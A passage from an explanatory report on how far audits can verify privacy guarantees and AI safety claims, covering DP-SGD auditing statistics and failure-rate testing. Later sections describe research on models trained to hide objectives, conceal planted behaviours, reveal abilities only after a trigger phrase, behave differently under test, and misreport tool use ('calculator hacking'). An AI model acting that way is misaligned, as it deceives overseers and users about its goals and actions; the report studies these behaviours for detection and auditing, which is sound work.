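Annamalai and colleagues see assurance in an audit's failure to refute a guarantee. That assurance comes with a confidence level, but as usually calculated, the level only limits the chance of refuting a true guarantee. At 99.999% confidence, an audit has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of making that error. The confidence level does not measure the audit's detection power, which is its chance of catching a false guarantee.

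Raising the confidence level makes a false guarantee more likely to pass. For example, 500 models of each kind would be enough to refute the backpropagation clipping claim at 99% confidence. At 99.999%, the lower limit for true positives falls from around 14 to around 9, and the upper limit for false positives rises from around 7 to around 15. Because the first limit is now below the second, the lower bound is zero and the broken program passes. Someone who chose the stricter level for a critical application would have got less protection.

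An audit that finds no violation can assure users that there is none, subject to chance, if the audit is tight. Annamalai and colleagues call an audit tight if it never underestimates the true privacy loss, so that it rejects every implementation that leaks more than it claims to. They note that an audit that passes programs with twice the permitted leakage is not much use for finding bugs. In their survey, they found tight audits mostly for simple algorithms, such as adding noise once to a single result, and hardly any for DP-SGD when the auditor sees only the final model.

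An audit that comes close to the true value for a correct program may still miss a particular bug. The rounding problem in Opacus, for example, arises only at a few dataset sizes, so an auditor who tested only other sizes would miss it, however good her attack. To know that her audit would catch the violations that matter, she has to know something about how the program works, because Gilbert and McMillan's results show that she cannot learn this from its outputs alone.

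Failed attacks can still be good evidence. Aerni and colleagues point out that much practical cryptography, including the widely used AES cipher, has no proof that bases its security on a well-understood mathematical problem. People trust AES largely because many capable cryptanalysts have had its full description for decades and have not broken it. A single auditor's failure to break a system with one kind of attack in a few weeks is much weaker evidence.

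### Claims about AI models

The claim that Fable's safeguards prevent certain tasks, taken literally, is harder to test than a privacy guarantee because it has no exact definition of success. Gilbert and McMillan's theorems are about privacy, but the problem of rare outputs applies here too. A model that does something disastrous once in a billion conversations will probably look the same as one that never does in a test of a million conversations.

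Claims about what a model cannot do have the same structure. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot help a novice make a weapon, the claim covers every way of prompting the model, every tool someone might connect to it and, if someone can get the weights, every kind of further training. A test shows only how well the model did with the methods the testers used. *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can therefore establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. A low score is ambiguous in the same way as a low lower bound on ε, since it may be due to a weak model or to weak testing.

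One can reply that a developer only needs to show that the people who might misuse the model could not get dangerous help from it, not that every conceivable method would fail. If testers have more skill, time and access than those people, and the model still falls far short, it is reasonable to conclude that it is not yet dangerous in that way. Abilities also tend to be correlated, so a model that fails the easy steps of a task is unlikely to complete the whole task.

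This reply is convincing when the shortfall is large, but it assumes that performance does not jump between the conditions tested and the ones that matter, which is much like Gorla and colleagues' smoothness assumption. Test scores alone cannot establish this. If someone had trained a model to reveal an ability only after a certain phrase, testers who did not know the phrase would see an ordinary low score. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after testing ends, so the shortfall has to be large enough to allow for methods that nobody has thought of yet.

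Unlike a guarantee, a claim that a model can do something can be confirmed by one verified success. Any number of failures may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly. One success does not show how often the model will succeed, and estimating that requires a proper sample.

Many process claims can also be confirmed directly. To check whether OpenAI ran its alignment evaluation before giving staff access to a model, an auditor can compare the dated results with the access logs. She has to consider whether the records are genuine, but does not have to search an endless space of possible attacks.

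Tests also cannot prove a process claim that covers every case. Anthropic states that safety checks run on every user request, but however many test requests are checked correctly, another request could still skip the checks. An auditor might do better to read the code and see whether any request can reach the model without going through them.

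## What clean test results establish about failure rates

Clean test results can put an upper bound on how often a model fails, but they cannot show that it never fails. If an auditor draws n independent trials from the real conditions of use and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

### The rule of three

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean result would be. To find the p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, set

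(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Ten thousand clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

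Raising the confidence level takes relatively few extra trials. If n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99%, and 11.5/n at 99.999%, so establishing the same limit at 99.999% takes less than four times as many trials as at 95%. Cutting the limit to a tenth at the same confidence level takes ten times as many. A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, which the auditor can offset by running more trials.

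The confidence level here measures the test's power to detect failures, unlike in a privacy audit. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, the test has at least a 95% chance of catching a failure. The auditor can calculate this chance before testing because she samples at random from a known set of conditions and does not have to guess where the failures are.

### When the assumptions fail

The upper limit that a clean test result places on the failure rate applies only to the conditions sampled. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Many AI evaluations use prompts written or chosen to be difficult. These are good for finding failures, but they do not show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

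OpenAI has tried to test models under more realistic conditions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation gave 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

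Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation software and the real product, so using real prompts was not enough to reproduce real conditions. At the simulated rate, a run of 30,000 conversations would probably have shown no failures. The rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 10 per 100,000, less than a third of the true rate. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and running more trials would not correct for that.

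Trials are not independent when they share a cause of failure. Suppose 1% of prompts always make a model fail and the rest never do. An auditor who tries 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing all of the bad ones, whether she collects one answer to each prompt or a thousand. If she collects a thousand and counts them all as independent, she might report 100,000 clean trials and an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 100,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100.

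Real models are less extreme, but their answers still depend heavily on wording. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot paraphrase 309 harmful requests and found that ordinary rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to about one in five. An auditor therefore learns more by testing many different prompts than by sampling many answers to a few prompts.

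Layers of protection can fail together too. Littlewood and Strigini discuss critical systems in which separate teams write different versions of the same program, so that one version can work correctly where another fails. In experiments, this helped much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. The same is probably true of AI safeguards. If a model and a filter each let through one dangerous request in 1,000, together they let through one in a million only if their failures are independent. They may not be, because a well-disguised request may get past both.

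A person or program also has to judge whether each answer is a failure. A grader that misses half of the failures at random only doubles the limit, to 6/n. If it misses a whole type of failure, such as harmful advice in a language it handles badly, a clean result gives no limit for that type. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million trials, and someone must check them all before calling the result clean.

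As testing increases, doubts about the tests themselves become relatively more important. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisit their earlier argument and observe that cheaper computing had made very long tests feasible, so confidence now depended more on whether the testing software and the judge of correct answers could be trusted. If there is a 2% chance that the grader cannot recognise the failures that matter, clean trials alone, however many, cannot justify much more than 98% confidence.

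The rule applies least to attackers, because they choose their inputs and can try again. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with downloadable weights. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer when 10,000 answers were sampled for each. A request that succeeds on average once in 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if it is sent 10,000 times. A failure rate for attacks therefore means little without the attacker's skill and number of attempts. Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-6 Astra at least specifies 15 attempts.

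### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would run for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average to appear.

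Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to examine whether testers could save time by fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Testing tends to find the bugs that cause the most failures first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

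AI developers can test much faster than this, since a conversation takes seconds and they can run many at once. Three million trials is realistic. But to be 95% confident of less than one expected failure in N uses, a developer needs 3N clean trials. That is feasible for a system people rarely use, and Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for systems that take inputs slowly. It is not feasible for a chatbot that answers billions of queries a day.

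Could other evidence make up the difference? Littlewood and Strigini answer with Bayesian statistics, in which test results update what an observer already believed. An observer who starts with almost no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees a system run for t₀ hours without failing, should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

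They then ask how confident the observer must have been before the test to give the system a 50% chance of lasting a million hours after seeing only 1,000 hours without a failure. In one of their examples, she must already have given it a 46% chance, so almost all of her confidence came from what she believed before the test.

Such beliefs can have good grounds, but Littlewood and Strigini find that the usual grounds are too weak. If a company's development method has met the standard in all ten previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so again is 11 in 12. This assumes that the new project is like the old ones. Nobody had a good measure of that similarity for software, and it seems at least as hard to judge for a new AI model with new abilities. Mathematical proofs are stronger evidence, but the real system may not match them, as with backpropagation clipping.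 Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to establish a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours.

In 2011 they still held this view, but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence testers can collect about it. In 1993 they had advised against depending on software to be this reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which encouraged the use of separate safety mechanisms.

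### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a model refuses a dangerous request, there is usually still a small probability that it would have complied. A tester can estimate that probability, which a simple count of failures ignores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that have not happened yet.

Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the small probabilities, and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives reason to expect the highest scores to fall roughly on a straight line. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000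 test prompts, those ten scores cover the range from the worst 1% of prompts to the worst 0.1%, and the extended line predicts the score of the worst prompt in 100,000.

The test used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to predict the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all settings, it was that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. About a third of the forecasts were too low and so understated the risk.

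Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers would not adapt.

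The method did worse in a later test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, and predicted the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though it covered a set of prompts only about eight times the size of the set it was based on.

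Their explanation is that the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one lacks. If a model's behaviour on common prompts is a poor guide to its behaviour on the rare kind, no forecast based on common prompts can work. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models to make the forecasts accurate. In their two main experiments, this training cut the squared error by a factor of 14 to 60. It could help developers, but an auditor would still have to ask whether it covered the rare prompts that matter.

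Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolation by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. This technique, importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's weights, and its estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original produces, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead samples from the original model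 and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the worst results on unseen requests, with good accuracy. But they split their paraphrases at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both the test set and the "unseen" set. Forecasting is harder in real deployment, where users ask about things that nobody tested. Williams and colleagues note that even deliberately oversampling risky conversations could miss a failure that only becomes possible when a model gets a new tool.

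### Restating developers' claims

OpenAI's figures for prompt injection are already failure rates, though only for the attacks in those tests. Some other claims can easily be restated as failure rates. For example, Anthropic says that safety checks run on every user request. If an auditor sampled three million requests at random and found that all of them had gone through the checks, she could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million skip them. She would need a record of requests that does not depend on the checks, since a request that skipped them might also be missing from their log. Her result would not establish that the checks run on every request, and a single user with a reliable way around them might account for all the requests that skip them.

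The claim that Fable's safeguards prevent certain tasks can also be stated as a failure rate, but the rate depends heavily on which requests the developer counts. If one request in 10,000 asks for help with a forbidden task, and the safeguards fail on half of those requests, the failure rate is one in 20,000 over all requests but one in two over requests for forbidden tasks. An auditor should sample only from requests for forbidden tasks. Even then, the result would show how often the safeguards fail against the people who currently make such requests, not against a skilled attacker.

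An average failure rate can also hide failures concentrated in one group, as it did in evaluations of privacy defences. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 uses overall, and every failure affects speakers of a language that accounts for one use in 1,000. Those speakers see it fail one time in ten. A worst-case claim would cover them, but a failure-rate claim does so only if the developer states a separate rate for them and tests enough of their conversations to support it.

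Restating a claim as a failure rate helps least with catastrophes. Anthropic's statement that expected harm from known misalignment is low depends on both how often failures happen and how bad they are. If a single failure could be catastrophic, even one in a billion uses may be too many, and showing that the rate is lower would take about three billion realistic trials without a failure, which no developer can run. Testers have to use milder stand-ins, such as whether a model will disable a monitor in a simulated office. Clean trials can put an upper bound on how often the model fails these tests, but testers need separate evidence that the results predict catastrophic failures.

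## How close a privacy audit comes to the true privacy loss

Privacy auditors can measure how much their tests miss, which people who test AI models for rare failures seldom can. An auditor runs her attack on a program she knows is correct and whose ε she can calculate, then compares the attack's lower bound with that ε. An audit is tighter when its lower bound is closer to the calculated value.

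Passing an audit is stronger evidence for a developer's claim when the audit's lower bound on ε tends to be close to the true value. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 4 for a program whose true ε is 8. If the auditor's method gives a lower bound of about 3 for programs like this, the false claim passes because 3 is below 4. A true claim of 4 would also pass, so the result barely helps the auditor tell a true claim from a false one. A method that gave a bound of 7 would refute the false claim. A bound of about 3 is realistic, since one well-known method gives about 3.3 when ε is 8.

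A low bound can also mean that the ε from the proof overstates how much the program leaks. Some researchers have relied on this possibility and trained models with an ε of 100,000 because attacks on the models seemed to reveal little. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) investigated which explanation was right for DP-SGD by making the attacker stronger in steps.

### Six attackers

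The privacy guarantee proved for DP-SGD holds even against an attacker who can see the model after every training step, insert any gradient and choose all the other data. Few real attackers can do all of this. Nasr and colleagues built six attackers, ranging from one with no more access than a customer to one who uses every power assumed in the proof.

The weakest attacker queries the finished model and guesses whether one ordinary record was in the training data. Against a model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a proven ε of 4, this attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The audit formula gives an estimate of about 2.1 for ε from these rates. However, the rates came from only 1,000 trials, and using their 95% confidence limits instead lowers the bound to 0.31.

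The next attacker designs the record herself, using practice models to find one that will change the trained model as much as possible. This raised the bounds to roughly a tenth of the proven values. The attack is realistic wherever outsiders can contribute data. The designed record also represents a person whose real data are very unusual.

Letting the attacker see the model after every training step raised the audit's lower bound on ε only slightly. For a model trained on shopping records with a proven ε of 2, the bound with this access was 0.25. It rose to 0.37 when the attacker could also swap in a new record at each step. No real dataset changes like that, but the proof covers this case because it analyses each step separately. When the attacker could insert gradients directly, the bound was 0.3 against a proven ε of 1. This can happen in federated learning, where many devices train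 a shared model and send in gradients instead of their data.

The strongest attacker chooses the whole dataset and the training settings. She labels every image with the untrained model's own prediction, so that the other records produce no gradients to obscure the one from her record. She also sets the learning rate to zero, so that the noise never changes the model. Her audit gave a lower bound on ε of 3.6, compared with the proven upper bound of 4. The privacy guarantee covers this case, even though nobody would train a model this way because it learns nothing.

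The proven ε is therefore close to the true privacy loss for the attacker the proof assumes. A better analysis of DP-SGD could lower ε substantially only by assuming a weaker attacker. The experiments could not establish how much ordinary training leaks, because someone might still find a better attack that uses only realistic powers.

### Reading the noise at every step

Two years later, a largely different team got nearly tight results without a contrived dataset. Their audit needed only two training runs, where earlier audits had needed thousands (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023, *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*).

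The canary is a gradient rather than a record. It is zero for every weight in the model except one, where it has the largest size that clipping allows. At each training step, the auditor takes the noisy gradient totals for one batch with the canary and another without it, and measures each total in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the measurements scatter around 0 without the canary and around 1 with it. A single training run provides thousands of these measurements.

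The other improvement is in the statistics. DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, so the two sets of measurements form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called μ, and it determines ε for any given δ. An auditor can work out μ from her error rates:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(1 − TPR)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If μ is 0.25, which corresponds to an ε of about 1 when δ is 0.00001, an attacker with a false positive rate of 23% can achieve a true positive rate of at most 31%. Even for this best possible attack, the usual formula gives an ε of only ln(0.31/0.23), or about 0.3. The new formula gives 0.74 − 0.49 = 0.25, which is the correct μ and therefore yields the correct ε.

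The usual formula comes close to the true ε only at very low error rates, which take a huge number of trials to measure. In one comparison, it needed 100 million measurements to give a tight bound, while the new formula needed 1,000. The new formula needs fewer measurements because the auditor uses knowledge of the noise's shape to infer how often rare outputs occur from common ones. Assuming a noise shape is similar to the smoothness assumption in Gorla and colleagues' work, but here the algorithm's design gives the auditor a reason to believe the assumption.

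At a proven ε of 8, Nasr and colleagues got bounds between 5.8 and 7.1, depending on the model, the dataset and the statistical method. With the same access, the usual formula and ordinary confidence limits gave 3.3 to 4.1.

They then planted errors in a program with a claimed ε of 1.27. When the noise was slightly too small, making the true ε 1.57, the new method detected the violation. The older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. In another test, the program could draw only 100 different sets of noise, an exaggerated version of a mistake in a published example for JAX, Google's machine learning library. The new method detected this error, but two of the three older ones did not. Every method detected the error in a program that clipped gradients after averaging them instead of before. The older methods gave bounds on ε below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained,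 while the new one gave a bound above 35.

Getting these results requires altering the training program to accept inserted gradients and reveal every noisy total. The auditor also measures the leakage of single steps and relies on a theorem to add it up over the whole run. In most of the experiments the canary entered every batch, so the audit did not test how the program chooses its batches. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the audit would probably miss a mistake in how batches are chosen. Lebeda and colleagues' example of fixed-size batches shows that such mistakes can be serious.

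Auditors can do without some of this access. With a Wide ResNet, a common type of image model, canaries made from specially designed images worked nearly as well as inserted gradients when ε was below 10, provided that the auditor saw every training step. When the auditor saw only the finished model, the best bound at a proven ε of 8 was about 1.6, and getting it required training 2,000 models. In 2021, seeing every step had hardly helped, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the finished model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence of steps. The later results suggest that the 2021 attackers made poor use of what they saw. The comparison is not exact, though, because the tests on finished models also included the random choice of batches.

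### Many canaries in one training run

Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, so developers are unlikely to repeat it for an auditor. In *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) get their statistics from many canaries in one model instead of one canary in many models.

The auditor prepares a set of canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. She trains the model once and gives every canary a score, such as how well the model predicts it. Then she guesses that the canaries with the highest scores were in the data and those with the lowest scores were not. She can decline to guess about the rest.

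Before she sees the model, the odds that any one canary is in the data are even. When δ is zero, the guarantee lets the output multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so each guess is right with probability at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

Steinke and colleagues prove that 100 guesses about one model count as 100 separate pieces of evidence, even though the same run produced all the scores, as long as δ is very small. Even if someone told the auditor how all the earlier coins had landed, the privacy guarantee would still limit her chance of guessing the next one. Her total is therefore no more likely to be high than if she had made 100 independent guesses, each with that maximum chance of being right.

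Suppose she gets 80 of 100 guesses right. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the simplest estimate of ε is ln 4, or 1.39. But she may have been lucky. If ε were 0.96, each guess could be right at most 72% of the time, and she would have at most a 5% chance of getting 80 or more right. Her lower bound at 95% confidence is therefore about 0.96. If she got 800 of 1,000 right, the estimate would still be 1.39, but the bound would rise to about 1.25.

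The number of guesses limits how large an ε an auditor can demonstrate. If the auditor made 100 guesses and all were right, the lower bound on ε would be only about 3.5. Showing that ε is above 8 would take almost 9,000 guesses with no mistakes.

Steinke and colleagues audited a model trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4. With access to every training step, they got a lower bound of 1.8, and the canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. An audit like this takes little more computation than the training itself, but a developer could claim an ε of 2 for the same program and pass, because 2 is above that bound.

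### What guess-counting cannot detect

Better canaries would not always close the gap. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2026) gives three toy programs that do not satisfy any finite ε, yet even the best possible one-run auditor does little better than chance on them.

One version of the "name and shame" algorithm picks one record at random and publishes it. The auditor can be certain about that record, but one correct guess proves nothing, because a coin flip would be right half the time. She needs many guesses to get a statistically meaningful result, but she learns nothing about the other records, so her success rate falls towards 50% as she makes more guesses.

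The program "All or nothing" publishes its entire input with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The auditor gets every guess right in the first case and half of them right in the second, so her average success rate is 1/2 + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%. With p that small, she will probably see no output, because she runs the program only once.

The XOR program takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the entries but one can work out the last one exactly from the output, which differential privacy is meant to prevent. A one-run auditor sets all the entries by coin flip and then has to guess them from the output. The output by itself gives her no information about any single entry, so her success rate is exactly 50% for any list of more than two entries.

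These limits apply to auditors who count correct guesses. Someone who read the output of "name and shame" and saw a canary printed in full would know that the program was not private. An auditor who could run the programs many times would also discover that none of the three is private. With XOR, for example, she could fix every entry but one and watch the output flip whenever she changed the remaining entry. Keinan and colleagues prove that with the right pair of datasets and enough runs, the bound from a traditional audit approaches the true ε for every program. But Gorla and colleagues showed that the auditor may have no way of knowing how many runs are enough.

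Specialists disagree about how much this matters for DP-SGD. DP-SGD sums the gradients of everything in a batch, so the canaries can obscure one another. Keinan and colleagues consider this interference a large remaining obstacle. Annamalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the known obstacles do not particularly limit DP-SGD and that tight one-run audits of it might be possible.

### Choosing the threshold afterwards

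Some published bounds are also higher than the evidence supports. Many researchers tried several guessing thresholds on their results and reported the highest bound. With enough thresholds, one will probably give a high bound by chance. Nasr and colleagues conceded in 2023 that such a bound is "technically not valid", but noted that the practice had become common. One-run auditors do something similar when they choose the number of guesses after seeing the scores.

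Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, recalculated the results of earlier audits with valid methods, and the bounds fell by between 5% and 93%. The one-run bounds fell by only 13% to 15% at a proven ε of 8. Without the correction, audits gave a bound above the proven ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence level allows. At 95% confidence, such audits would wrongly find a violation in a correct program up to one time in five.

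Choosing a threshold and calculating the bound from the same results can inflate the bound. Hardly anyone noticed this mistake because most audits were so loose that even an inflated bound stayed well below the proven value. As audits become tighter, the mistake is more likely to produce a false accusation. An auditor can easily avoid it by choosing the threshold on one set of results and calculating the bound from another, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they discarded their first models. She can also require a higher confidence level for each threshold the more thresholds she tries, which uses all the data but can make the bound lower than necessary.

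### Fitting curves instead of guessing

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, June 2026) scores each canary by adding up its measurements over the whole training run, without using guesses or thresholds. A sum of many small random contributions tends to follow a bell curve, so the scores of the included canaries form one curve and those of the excluded canaries another. The auditor estimates the centre and width of both curves, allows for sampling error, and takes the smallest ε compatible with the data.

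Their settings show how much information guessing discards. At an ε of 8, the centres of the two curves are theoretically about 4.1 apart, and each curve has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Because the curves overlap, an auditor who guessed about every canary would be right only about 78% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.3. She can do better by guessing only about the most extreme scores, but then she has few guesses to count.

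Agrawal and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 canaries, which lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. At a proven ε of 8, their audit gave a lower bound of about 6.7, compared with 3.3 from Steinke and colleagues' method and 4.7 from a refinement of that method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025). The refinement still counts guesses but also accounts for the trade-off between errors that the noise allows.

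They also planted three errors in the program while its claimed ε stayed at 8. A bound above 8 exposes the error:

| Program | True ε | Guess-counting | Refined guess-counting | Fitted curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many training steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Records enter batches twice as often as assumed | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

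Guess-counting missed all three errors, even the one that raised ε to 22. The refined version missed the extra training steps, and the fitted curves detected all three errors. The last error concerns how the program draws its batches, which the 2023 audits of single steps mostly did not test. For true values of ε between 8 and 12, even the best method gives bounds that are about four-fifths of the true value, so it would probably miss an error that raised ε from 8 to 9.

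The method assumes that the auditor can insert gradients and see every step. It also assumes that each canary contributes the full amount that clipping allows, which an inserted gradient does by design, and that the real training records contribute nothing in the canary's direction. Agrawal and colleagues tested this last assumption by comparing the scores with simulations that left out the real records. They found no visible difference except in the extreme tails, where they had few scores to compare. The scores must also follow bell curves closely, even far from the centre, because rare outputs determine ε. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that, with their settings, the scores depart from a bell curve by far less than δ.

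That calculation applies to a program that works roughly as designed. Agrawal and colleagues point out that all three planted errors moved or stretched the curves without changing their shape. A bug that published a record outright once in 10,000 runs would leave almost every score unchanged, so an auditor who fitted bell curves to the scores would miss it.

### Speed, realism and tightness

Annamalai and colleagues want audits to be efficient, end-to-end and tight. An efficient audit runs the program only once or twice. In an end-to-end audit, the auditor supplies inputs to the unmodified program and examines its outputs. A tight audit produces an estimate close to the true privacy loss. The 45 papers the team reviewed in early 2025 included audits with all three properties only for simple mechanisms. Even for those mechanisms, the best one-run method could need millions of planted records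 to be tight.

For DP-SGD, researchers had achieved at most two of the three. One end-to-end audit was tight, but only for logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. The best one-run bound at an ε of 8 was about 4.5, even when the auditor could insert gradients and see every step. Agrawal and colleagues have since closed much of that gap, but their audit is not end-to-end. An inserted gradient bypasses the code that computes gradients from real records, so the audit could miss a mistake in that code.

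End-to-end audits of neural networks remain slow and loose. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) improved on earlier bounds by choosing unfavourable starting weights, which requires the auditor to have some control over how training begins. Annamalai and colleagues still do not consider the result tight.

Some of the remaining gap may be real protection. A developer who releases only the finished model hides the intermediate ones, which may well keep information from attackers, but nobody has proved how much for neural networks in general. An auditor who gets a bound of 1.6 from finished models therefore cannot tell whether the program is sound, with an ε of 2, or adds so little noise that the proof supports only an ε of 8.

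## How often an AI safety audit would catch a false claim

Unlike a privacy auditor, an auditor of AI safety claims usually has no proven limit on what the model might do to compare her results with. If she looks for a way to make Fable help with a weapon and finds none, she can't tell how close she came. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

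Researchers test auditors by training a model to misbehave in a chosen way, giving it to auditors who don't know what the misbehaviour is, and measuring how often they find it. That rate is an estimate of how likely the audit is to catch a flaw, at least one of that kind.

### Finding a planted flaw

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the biases of a reward model, an automated grader used in training, and to keep this objective secret. They then challenged four teams of researchers to find the objective. Three teams succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. All four teams examined the same model with the same flaw, so the result is weak evidence of how often auditors would find other flaws. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer.

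Researchers can have AI agents repeat an audit from scratch as often as they like. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. The agent solved the same challenge in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data were key to solving the challenge, and ordinary customers have access to neither. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used the same challenge while developing the agent. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious transcripts to identify them.

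AuditBench is far more varied. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another invents citations about AI safety. All of them were trained not to admit the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as the auditor and ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools. The auditor ended each run with ten guesses about the behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The success rate was 35.5% with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write a wide variety of text for the target to continue.

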